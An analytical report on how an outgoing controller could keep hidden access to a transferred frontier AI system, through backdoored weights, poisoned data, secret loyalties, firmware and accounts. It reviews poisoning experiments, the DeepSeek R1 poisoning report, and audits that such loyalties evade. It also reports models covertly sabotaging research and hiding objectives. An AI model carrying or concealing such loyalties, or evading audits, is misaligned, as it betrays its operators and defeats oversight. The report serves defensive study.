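# Hidden retained access after a transfer of frontier AI: backdoored models, code, machines and accounts

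## What changes hands, and how a former controller could keep access

In a transfer of a frontier AI system, one organisation (the outgoing controller) gives up control of a model at the leading edge of capability, and another (the receiving custodian) takes over running and developing it. The outgoing controller may be a laboratory, a state or another body. The transfer formally ends when the custodian has the files, the machines and the passwords. But the outgoing controller built most of what it delivers, and it could have left itself an undeclared way to influence, read or command the system later. This is called retained access, and anything deliberately placed in the system to provide it is an implant. The custodian has to decide how far to trust the system, and much of the evidence it can consult comes from the outgoing controller.

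A state might take over a laboratory. Ackerman (2026) argues for this in the United States in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while Adam Thierer rejects central control and public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A state might also pass a model to an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes several institutions, including an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would probably start from models that one of its members had already trained. Or one company might buy another's models and staff. Outside frontier AI, the joint venture for TikTok's American operations raised the same worry about retained access, in that case to a recommendation algorithm.

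### From training to deployment

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, a program sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random values, gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word fragment, or token, with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text and code, much of it from the public internet. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a model with five trillion weights, which would train on 100 trillion tokens at twenty tokens per weight.

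A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers train it to do so through fine-tuning, also called post-training. They first use much smaller sets of example answers, most of them private. They then use reinforcement learning, in which human raters or an automatic grader score the model's answers and training strengthens the kinds that score well. In deployment, engineers load the weights onto servers, add standing instructions and filters, connect the model to tools and accounts, and open it to users.

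In practice the stages overlap. According to the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, frontier models are never really finished, because companies release them in steps and keep fine-tuning them while people use them. The custodian is therefore likely to receive one version in use and the next still in development.

### The inventory

The glossary in *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, distinguishes an AI model (the trained network with its architecture and weights) from an AI system (a model integrated into something larger). A custodian that takes over the system receives much more than the set of very large files that make up the model.

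| Item | What it is | What the custodian needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The numbers of the model now in service | Running the model |
| Earlier checkpoints | Snapshots of the weights from various points in training | Comparing versions, or resuming from an earlier one |
| Training data | Text, code and graded examples, with the filters that selected them | Searching for tampering, or training a replacement |
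| Code | The programs that train, serve and monitor the model | Operating and changing the system |
| Build tools | Compilers and libraries that turn source code into running programs | Rebuilding those programs independently |
| Clusters | Servers, AI chips and network equipment, with their built-in software | Computing power |
| Accounts and keys | Logins, passwords and cryptographic credentials for people and programs | Controlling who and what may act |
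| Running agents | Copies of a model at work on tasks, with permissions of their own | Continuing the work, or stopping it |
| Staff knowledge | What employees know and never wrote down | Making sense of everything else |

Some of these items, such as checkpoints, arrive incomplete even from an honest outgoing controller. For a full audit trail, Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot at every training step, perhaps with the data batch, random seeds and update size, but they concede that storage would become a major bottleneck. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a five-trillion-weight model takes up ten terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would need a million terabytes for the weights alone. A custodian will therefore get a sparse series of snapshots chosen by the outgoing controller.

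Running agents have only recently become a large part of what would change hands. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026, and reports that by November its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. ("Handoff" in the title means delegating work from people to AI agents, not a transfer between organisations.) These figures also cast doubt on how much staff know about the company's code and its agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, almost all of them unread by any employee. Interviews with departing engineers would still help, but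 there may be parts of the code that no one at the laboratory has ever understood.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, is the usual tool for checking that the file has arrived intact. A hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a string that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. Suppose the outgoing controller announces *h* = *H*(*W*) for its weights *W*, and the custodian computes *H*(*W′*) for the file *W′* that arrived. If *H*(*W′*) = *h*, then *W′* and *W* are for every practical purpose the same file.

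This rules out damage on the way and substitution by a third party, provided that the third party could not also replace the announced value of *h*. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes against an adversary who trains a poisoned copy of a model separately and swaps it for the real one. But a hash only identifies the file's bytes and doesn't show what they do. If the implant was already in *W* when the outgoing controller computed *h*, it arrives intact and the hashes match. *ServeGuard* (2026) claims that model hubs, vendors and regulators have no way at all to tell whether a file is harmless. That is a strong claim from a paper that offers its own remedy. Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful. They think that examining a model's internals often exposes backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met) that testing from outside would miss.

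A hash is more useful the earlier it was recorded. If a laboratory had given an outside body the hash of each checkpoint on the day it saved the checkpoint, the custodian could later confirm that nobody had edited those files since, including after a transfer became likely. This would narrow the period in which somebody could have inserted an implant, though it would not rule one out.

Current records would give a new custodian little help in checking which version of a model it has received. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine model providers, looking for a chain linking the model name that a service returns, the snapshot that the provider evaluated for its safety report, and the content policy for that snapshot. It found no complete chain at any of the nine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports that investigators can already hash and sign weights and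 datasets, but lack "model version attestation", a way to prove which version of a model produced a given output. A custodian may therefore have only the outgoing controller's word that the weights it received are the ones that passed last year's safety tests.

### How the outgoing controller differs from an outside attacker

Most security work on AI models treats the laboratory as the defender. RAND's study of securing model weights, for example, is about protecting them from a range of malicious actors. In a transfer, the laboratory or someone in it is the possible attacker, which changes how much weight the evidence deserves.

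Planting a backdoor is harder for an outsider than for an insider. An outsider's main route is poisoned data, meaning training examples inserted to teach the model hidden behaviour, and outsiders can mostly place these only on the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the examples survive the filters, enter the training set or have the intended effect. Poisoning private fine-tuning data generally requires an insider, who can also read the filters and prepare data that passes them. A senior executive can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and pressure internal reviewers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) likewise treats leaders within AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties (a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests), and predicts that detection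 will be especially hard where the project is technically far ahead of the bodies overseeing it. Many conceivable transfers would involve such a gap, because a custodian as skilled as the laboratory would have less need of its model.

The outgoing controller has all the advantages of an insider and could have installed an implant at any time, from years before anyone discussed a transfer to the final week. It also wrote the documentation and supplies the comparison copies that the custodian will use to judge whether something looks odd. Banerjee and Aarne argue that direct tampering with weights is fairly easy to catch, because developers save snapshots and log the model's error during training, so a sudden jump stands out. That argument holds when the defender keeps these records, but in a transfer they come from the suspect. An earlier copy is therefore a clean reference only if the custodian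 has some independent reason to believe it is free of implants.

A transfer date also helps the outgoing controller decide when to insert a hidden loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies the end of training as the best time, since no later training can wear the loyalty away, but notes that an attacker inside a laboratory cannot count on training ever ending. With a transfer, the outgoing controller knows when training will stop, at least until the custodian resumes it.

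The custodian has some advantages of its own. It has physical possession of the machines and can disconnect them. An implant is also more likely to be the work of a few people than of thousands, so most of the laboratory's staff could testify honestly about how they built the system. There are few likely beneficiaries as well. The essay's estimate is about 25 high-priority candidates for a secret loyalty across the whole field, or 500 to 2,000 with every technical insider counted. In a transfer, the outgoing controller's leaders become the first candidates to consider. The custodian has to look beyond them, though, because a foreign intelligence service may have placed an implant without the laboratory's knowledge, and an entirely honest outgoing controller would then pass it on.

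### The three needs of retained access

Retained access requires an implant, a way for the outgoing controller to reach or activate it, and an effect worth having once it is active. If the custodian removes any one of these, the scheme fails.

The implant can be in four places. In the weights, it is a trained behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. In the code, it is a hidden function in the programs that train or serve the model, or in the tools that build those programs. It can also be in the firmware, the low-level software inside servers, chips and network equipment. There it runs beneath the operating system, where most inspection does not reach. In the accounts, it is an undeclared login, key or running agent.

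Blocking the former controller's route into the system works better against some kinds of retained access than others. An undeclared administrator account is useless if no outside connection reaches the machine. A backdoor in the weights is harder to isolate because its trigger, the input or circumstance that activates it, may arrive in an ordinary document or web page that the model reads. A secret loyalty may need no outside signal if the model can detect a suitable occasion without one. In that case, the custodian has to remove the implant or limit its effect. A former controller gains far less from a model that drafts text for people to check than from one that holds credentials or helps to train its own successor, but such restrictions also make the system less useful to the custodian.

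The logic is that of a product:

P(harm) = P(implant) × P(route open, given the implant) × P(effect, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the custodian puts the three factors at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. If no audit can lower the first factor, but careful disconnection cuts the second to 0.01, the product falls to 0.001. Network cables and permissions are also easier to inspect than trillions of weights, which is another reason to start with them. The weak point of the calculation is that the factors are not independent, since an outgoing controller who expects the custodian to cut the network will choose an implant that works without it.

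*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists similar conditions that must all hold, but only for secret loyalties. The principal, meaning the actor the loyalty serves, must succeed in training in the intended loyalty. The model must be able to conceal that loyalty, and must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it. The intended loyalty corresponds to the implant, and capability and placement correspond to the effect. Concealment replaces the route, because a loyalty that activates itself only has to stay hidden until then.

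A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense depended on these distinctions, although Anthropic was a supplier and had not transferred its model outright. The department designated the company a supply chain risk. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* describes a March 2026 filing in which government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour, before or during military operations. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company answered in an April filing that once the Pentagon deploys a model, Anthropic has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. If that is accurate, nobody at Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. But an alteration made before delivery would need no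 later contact, and the Pentagon would depend on its tests to find it. By late April a court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation, while a judge in California had granted Anthropic's request in a parallel case.

### Published guidance on transfers

Under provision 13.1 of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a developer or operator that transfers a model or its training data to another entity must involve the data custodians (the Code's term for those who control permissions on data) and securely dispose of the assets. Disposal would help by leaving the former owner without a copy to study. But if the former owner deletes old checkpoints that it never handed over, the new owner cannot compare the model with them.

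Other provisions would also help a custodian, though they were not written for one. Provision 5.1 requires a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections, 7.3 requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and 8.1.2 requires developers to release hashes of model components. The developer supplies the inventory and the hashes, so they share the weakness described above, that an outgoing controller will not list an account it wants to keep. The custodian re-runs the evaluations itself, but they will catch only behaviour that they happen to trigger. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, builds on the Code.

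*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a proposal for a chain of custody for advanced chips, with a record of who is responsible for each chip, random audits and in-person inspections. This is meant to catch diversion, but a chip with perfect records could still have altered firmware.

Banerjee and Aarne write that RAND's work gives laboratories a threat model and a defensive framework against theft of weights, but that no equivalent framework sets out the threats, security levels or defences for integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly modified a system. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary frameworks. The American government has meanwhile been developing its own review of frontier models, under a group led by the National Security Agency, with access for up to thirty days before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five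 questions the US government should answer*, the White House intends to keep the review framework secret, so a custodian elsewhere could not copy its tests.

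## Hidden behaviour in model weights: triggers and secret loyalties

Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions, which a reviewer who suspects a hidden function can read. A model learns its behaviour from examples. If the outgoing controller trained a hidden behaviour into it, that behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so the custodian has no line of code to find and delete. The behaviour could be as simple as producing nonsense in response to a particular phrase, or as complex as a lasting disposition to work for the former owner.

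### The range of hidden behaviours

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, slower or less reliable, from subversion, which trains it to serve the attacker's interests. Benchmarks reveal sabotage fairly easily. They divide subversion into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. The attacker might poison the data in the same way for a backdoor as for a secret loyalty. They argue that the two differ mostly in how capable the model is, since only a strong model could plan on the attacker's behalf.

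*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on the loyalty. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out one fixed in training. Together the two schemes give five kinds of behaviour that a custodian could inherit.

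| Kind | When it activates | What the model then does | Must the former controller send an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Whenever certain topics come up | Slants its answers | No |
| Basic backdoor | When the trigger appears | Gives a response fixed in training | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
| Password-activated loyalty | When a secret phrase appears | Chooses actions that help the principal | Yes |
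| Narrow loyalty | In one specific kind of situation | Favours the principal in a limited way | No, if the situation arises in ordinary use |
| General loyalty | Whenever the model judges that the moment is right | Chooses actions that help the principal | No |

A constant bias would suit a former owner that wanted to slowly influence what the custodian's officials read. Banerjee and Aarne worry about it least, because an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. They admit that people disagree about what a neutral answer is, and that a bias is harder to remove than to find.

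A basic backdoor gives the former owner one prepared effect, such as making the model write insecure code, refuse to act, or drop its safety rules. The effect occurs when the model encounters a trigger. If the custodian runs a public chat service, the former owner can type the trigger there, but if the model works only on internal files, they need an insider or a planted document to deliver it. Some triggers don't have to be sent because they are features of the setting, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to a particular government.

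CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes behaviour of this kind in DeepSeek-R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one example, the security company's researchers asked for web code and got a secure version. When they added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the code had severe security flaws and was not valid. The example does not show that anyone planted this behaviour, because models pick up odd associations from ordinary training data. A custodian that finds such a pattern therefore cannot assume that the fault was deliberate.

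A password-activated loyalty gives the former owner far more for the same single message, because the model works out for itself how to help. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, raises the possibility that copies of a model could pass the password to one another. If so, a custodian that inherited thousands of running agents would need to control what the agents write to one another as well as inputs from outside.

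For the narrow kind there is an exact definition in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), by Lamerton and Roger. Let *A* be the principal, *c* the activation condition, *M* the altered model and *M₀* the same model before alteration. Then

P_M(output favours *A* | *c*) > P_M₀(output favours *A* | *c*),

while without *c* the two models behave alike. The definition also requires that the model not reveal the loyalty and that the loyalty do harm when active. After a transfer, *c* could be any situation in which the interests of the old and new owners diverge, for instance a dispute over the terms of the transfer on which the custodian asks the model for advice. The former owner would not have to do anything.

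A general loyalty works differently from all of these. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon points out that an attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies both the trigger and the behaviour at training time, whereas one who instils a general loyalty specifies only a goal. The model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action. This would be the most valuable thing an outgoing controller could leave behind, because it would keep working after the custodian cut the model's outside connections and in situations nobody had foreseen. It would also be the hardest to steer, because the former owner could no longer tell the model that the owner's interests had changed.

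### How little a simple backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that attackers need to control a fixed share of a model's training data. A common assumption was 0.1%, or 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens. The experiments, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, were the largest on pre-training poisoning up to that time.

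The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about twenty tokens per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

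The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a piece of text is. For *n* tokens to which a language model assigns the probabilities *p₁* … *pₙ*, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 50 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. At about 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked equally well in both.

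A second set of experiments resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, using a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The same held when the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, and did about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor.

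An outgoing controller gains little from needing only 250 poisoned documents, since it can put as many as it likes into its own training set. The low number matters more to a custodian that hopes to find the poison by reading the data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model saw about 260 million of them. A random sample of 10,000 would then have roughly a 1% chance of including even one of the 250, and a reader would still have to recognise it.

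The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the realistic fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They planted only simple backdoors and do not know whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents. They leave for future work backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions in specific settings. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a model with five trillion weights is almost 400 times larger. Applying the figure of 250 poisoned documents to a frontier model is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because the number needed barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes.

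### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks of this kind are already happening, and give one example. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator reportedly placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. If the account is right, one person with no access to the company planted a working backdoor in a leading model.

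The only source they cite is a February 2025 post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, *Poison in the Pipeline*, so the evidence comes from the person who claims the success. A similar case shows why that calls for caution. Pliny got a chatbot from the Chinese model family Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers described this as poisoned training data, a term Pliny did not use. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks gave another explanation. He said the key phrase led the chatbot's search tool to Pliny's repository and the model followed what it found there, which would not require any change to the weights.

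It is uncertain whether the same explanation fits the R1 case. An investigator could test this by running the model with search switched off, and a custodian could test any suspicious behaviour the same way. If the behaviour disappears, the cause is planted text outside the model, which the custodian can block. If it remains, the cause is in the weights or in the standing instructions around them.

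### Why suspicion falls on senior insiders

Outsiders can plant crude triggers in a model, but a secret loyalty is probably harder to plant. Kwon expects it to need much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, because the model must learn who its principal is and pursue the principal's goal in unfamiliar situations. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that scattering text on the public internet is precise enough to do this, so a loyalty is more likely to come from people with access to the training itself.

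Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how leaders of AI projects, its main concern, could act without human accomplices. Today a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. If the company had replaced many engineers with AI systems trained to follow any legal instruction from management, the executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other human knowing. That generation would do the same to its successor, until a loyal system was deployed somewhere powerful, such as the armed forces. According to the report, this would require AI much more capable than any available when it was written, in April 2025.

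Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers differently. They consider states the most likely, because states have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging sensitive technology. They rate insiders only moderately likely, partly because insiders risk prison. The two rankings differ somewhat in scope, since one covers attacks of every kind and the other covers loyalties that could support a seizure of power. The disagreement matters less in a transfer, because an outgoing controller is by definition a senior insider and may also be a state.

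The threat of prison is also weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne note that American law on economic espionage clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but that nobody has tested whether the computer-fraud statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. An owner that altered its own model before agreeing to transfer it would be even harder to charge with unauthorised access. The transfer agreement could close part of this gap by requiring the outgoing controller to declare that it has planted no hidden behaviour, with a false declaration treated as fraud.

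### What researchers have built, and what remains conjecture

Researchers routinely build basic backdoors in the lab. Models with narrow loyalties have existed since 2026, when Lamerton and Roger trained openly available models to encourage users who supported a particular politician to commit extreme acts.

Later work has pushed the narrow kind a little further. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* started from one of those models, with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further with a second AI model judging its answers against a set of written principles. The experimenters sorted the model's disloyal answers into five categories and measured their variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer falls into one category and grows as they spread out. It rose from 0.54 to 0.81. The loyalty also became more precise, as the model's resistance to acting on behalf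 of the wrong person rose from 74% to 92%. The model learned more ways to act within the same narrow situation but did not learn to look for new ones. This was one small model with one principal, though, and most of the scores came from an AI judge that the experimenters call probably the weakest link.

A general loyalty of the kind Forethought describes remains conjecture, as does the idea that it could pass from one model generation to the next. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf. The research agenda by Kwon and colleagues states that loyalties which escape black-box audits "can already be trained into open-weight models", but this is consistent with that judgement because the models behind the statement have narrow loyalties. The agenda's other evidence is a deployed model, xAI's Grok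 4, which consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. The case shows that a bias towards one person can reach a publicly released model, but not that anyone can build a model that plans on that person's behalf.

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, also by Banerjee, is less reassuring than the report. It holds that training a model to be loyal in the intended way is already possible or nearly so, and that models will be capable of catastrophic harm once AI can automate AI research. It treats a model's ability to hide its loyalty as the least certain condition. Anthropic has since reported transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research that they objected to. Those models were not secretly serving anyone's interests, but a secretly loyal model would also need to act covertly. Banerjee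 and Aarne's judgement therefore still holds for general loyalties, but with less margin than its wording suggests. Published experiments also mostly use small models, while an outgoing controller would have its own frontier model.

### Reasons to doubt that an outgoing controller would try

An attacker may not get the loyalty it trained for. The essay cites an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. A model trained to favour one dictator might likewise favour authoritarian governments in general, which could expose the hidden loyalty. The essay acknowledges that there is little sign of this so far. In the work of Lamerton and Roger, and in another experiment that gave models a hidden fondness for the United Kingdom, the planted behaviour did not spread beyond what the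 researchers intended. A fondness is much easier to instil than a strategy, as Kwon notes of the second experiment, so these results provide little evidence about whether an attacker could direct a general loyalty at its intended target.

Backdoors may also fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They compared only three cases and drew no general rule. An outgoing controller cannot know how much the custodian will train the model after the transfer, and it will no longer be able to repair the backdoor.

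An attacker usually wants to confirm that the loyalty took hold, but can't do so easily. It needs a test that reveals the loyalty, and the essay points out that a defender might find the same test. The essay also raises the possibility that a defender with equal skill and computing power could plant loyalties in its own copies and study the traces they leave, but few custodians would have that skill or computing power.

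At least some of those who might plant a secret loyalty would have a lot to lose if they were discovered. A company that sells models to many customers would lose all of them if one buyer proved that it had planted a loyalty, and a researcher who was caught would probably never work at a frontier laboratory again. The custodian can raise the odds of discovery by giving the same work to models from unrelated developers and investigating any discrepancies, since one principal is unlikely to have planted a loyalty at every laboratory. It can also ask for the logs of what managers told the laboratory's AI agents to do, and for an explanation of any gaps, because an executive who used the agents to plant a loyalty would have had to give the order in fairly plain language.

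Deterrence is weakest in the transfers that give the most cause for suspicion. If a government takes over a laboratory against its will, the laboratory has no future customers to lose. A state that hands over a model under a treaty may think it can deny everything. It could cite Grok 4 as a precedent, since a model that favours its former owner might have learned to do so by accident.

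## What audits of the weights can find

A black-box audit looks for hidden behaviour by sending the model inputs and studying the outputs, as any customer could. A white-box audit also examines the weights and the activity inside the model while it runs. The custodian can do both after a transfer because it holds the files. White-box methods generally find more, but many compare the model with a clean reference, which is hard to get in a transfer.

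### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor can learn by questioning a model. They trained open Qwen-2.5-Instruct models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician. The roughly 60,000 training conversations included near misses, in which the user held no extreme views or supported somebody else, which taught the models to refuse in those cases. In 200 new conversations that should have triggered the loyalty, it appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the trigger and at most 1% of those about a different politician, so a user who talked to the models about other things would have seen an ordinary assistant.

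The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five ways of questioning. They asked directly, wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, did the same with a private scratchpad, prompted the model without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method used ten prompts with three answers to each, or thirty answers per model and level. An AI judge marked the answers that seemed to reveal the loyalty. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 71 of the 106 marked across the study.

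| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest share of answers revealing the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, and what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and whom this loyalty favours | 17% |
| 5 | Everything above | Not counted, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

At level 3 the auditor knew which situation activates the loyalty and still found nothing, probably because asking a model about a situation differs from putting it in that situation. The 17% at level 4 is five answers out of thirty, all from direct questions to the middle-sized model. Many other combinations of model and method at that level produced nothing. The researchers also trained three versions on data containing between 3% and 12.5% poisoned conversations, and no method got more than one revealing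 answer in thirty from those.

The 17% is a share of answers, not of models, so an auditor who asked that model all thirty questions would have received five true admissions. But Lamerton and Roger could pick out the true admissions because they knew what they had planted. A custodian would not know, and models often invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions. The custodian would have to treat each admission as a lead and test it by staging the situation the model described.

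A custodian can start by testing for loyalty to the most obvious suspects, the outgoing controller's leaders. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal together with each plausible activation condition, with perhaps 20 automated audits per pair, and they warn that the cost soon becomes prohibitive. Testing the 25 high-priority candidates from the first section under 100 conditions each would take 50,000 audits. Testing three leaders in 20 situations each, such as a dispute over the terms of the transfer, would take 1,200. A custodian could afford that, but would miss loyalty to anyone else and loyalty that activates only in other situations.

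### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that questions the model under audit. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, takes a plain-language instruction about what to look for. One model then invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the audited model, while another scores the transcripts for signs of trouble. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 such audits for each model and level. Up to level 4, the trained models scored close to the untrained originals.

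At level 5 the loyalty showed in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main models. The untrained model with 1.5 billion weights gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, against 40% for the trained version. Some models go along with extreme requests no matter who benefits, so an audit of this kind means little without a comparison. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model with four other politicians in place of the real principal, and the real one stood out on three of Petri's four scores. A custodian doesn't need a clean reference for this comparison, only to ask the same model about other people.

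Auditors do much better when they have access to more than the model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One successful technique used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the work, direct questioning under realistic conditions never succeeded. However, the objective affected the model's behaviour across many ordinary conversations, so the teams had far more to notice than they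 would with a loyalty confined to one situation.

### Reading the training data

The best results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* came from checking the training data. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was from one to five. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the top rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was. The method requires no knowledge of the principal or the activation condition, and the researchers argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

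These counts are small, and the monitor missed much of the poison. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% set should contain about twelve poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave five of them the top rating. It also gave that rating to two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2% of the clean ones. That false alarm rate is tolerable for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of conversations. But on the roughly 260 million documents estimated in the previous section for a 13-billion-weight model, it would leave people with more than five million clean documents to sort through. The poison in these experiments was also easy to recognise, because it showed a model encouraging violence. Lamerton and Roger cite newer work in which harmless-looking examples pass on a hidden trait, and concede that such data might evade monitoring entirely.

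In a transfer, the party handing over the model can evade the monitor more simply by leaving the poisoned examples out of the delivery. The custodian then reads a clean dataset that differs slightly from the one that trained the model. Nothing in the data would reveal the omission, so the custodian needs a record, made at the time of training, of what the dataset contained.

### Probes on internal activity

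While a model runs, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them,

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations and the auditor fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples of two contrasting kinds. If *s* passes a threshold for a new input, the probe raises an alarm.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models in which the company's researchers had planted backdoors that survived safety training. They built the probes from generic contrasting examples, and the probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave. This was encouraging because they needed no examples of the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out that such a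 probe still requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. They also cite work showing that an adversary who anticipates a defence based on internal activity can train a model to evade it. Lamerton and Roger also consider it an open question whether the 2024 result holds for models trained against detection. They propose white-box tests of their own loyal models but did not run any.

A probe also scores one input at a time, so it has nothing to detect if the trigger never appears during the audit. It is therefore better suited to everyday use, where it can check each request as the model processes it and stop the model before it acts.

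Later work has reduced the need for a hypothesis. Watch the Weights, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, extracts the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most, and flags inputs whose activations point unusually far along them. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with fewer than 1% false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the full range as 56% to 100%. The gain in accuracy requires having the original model.

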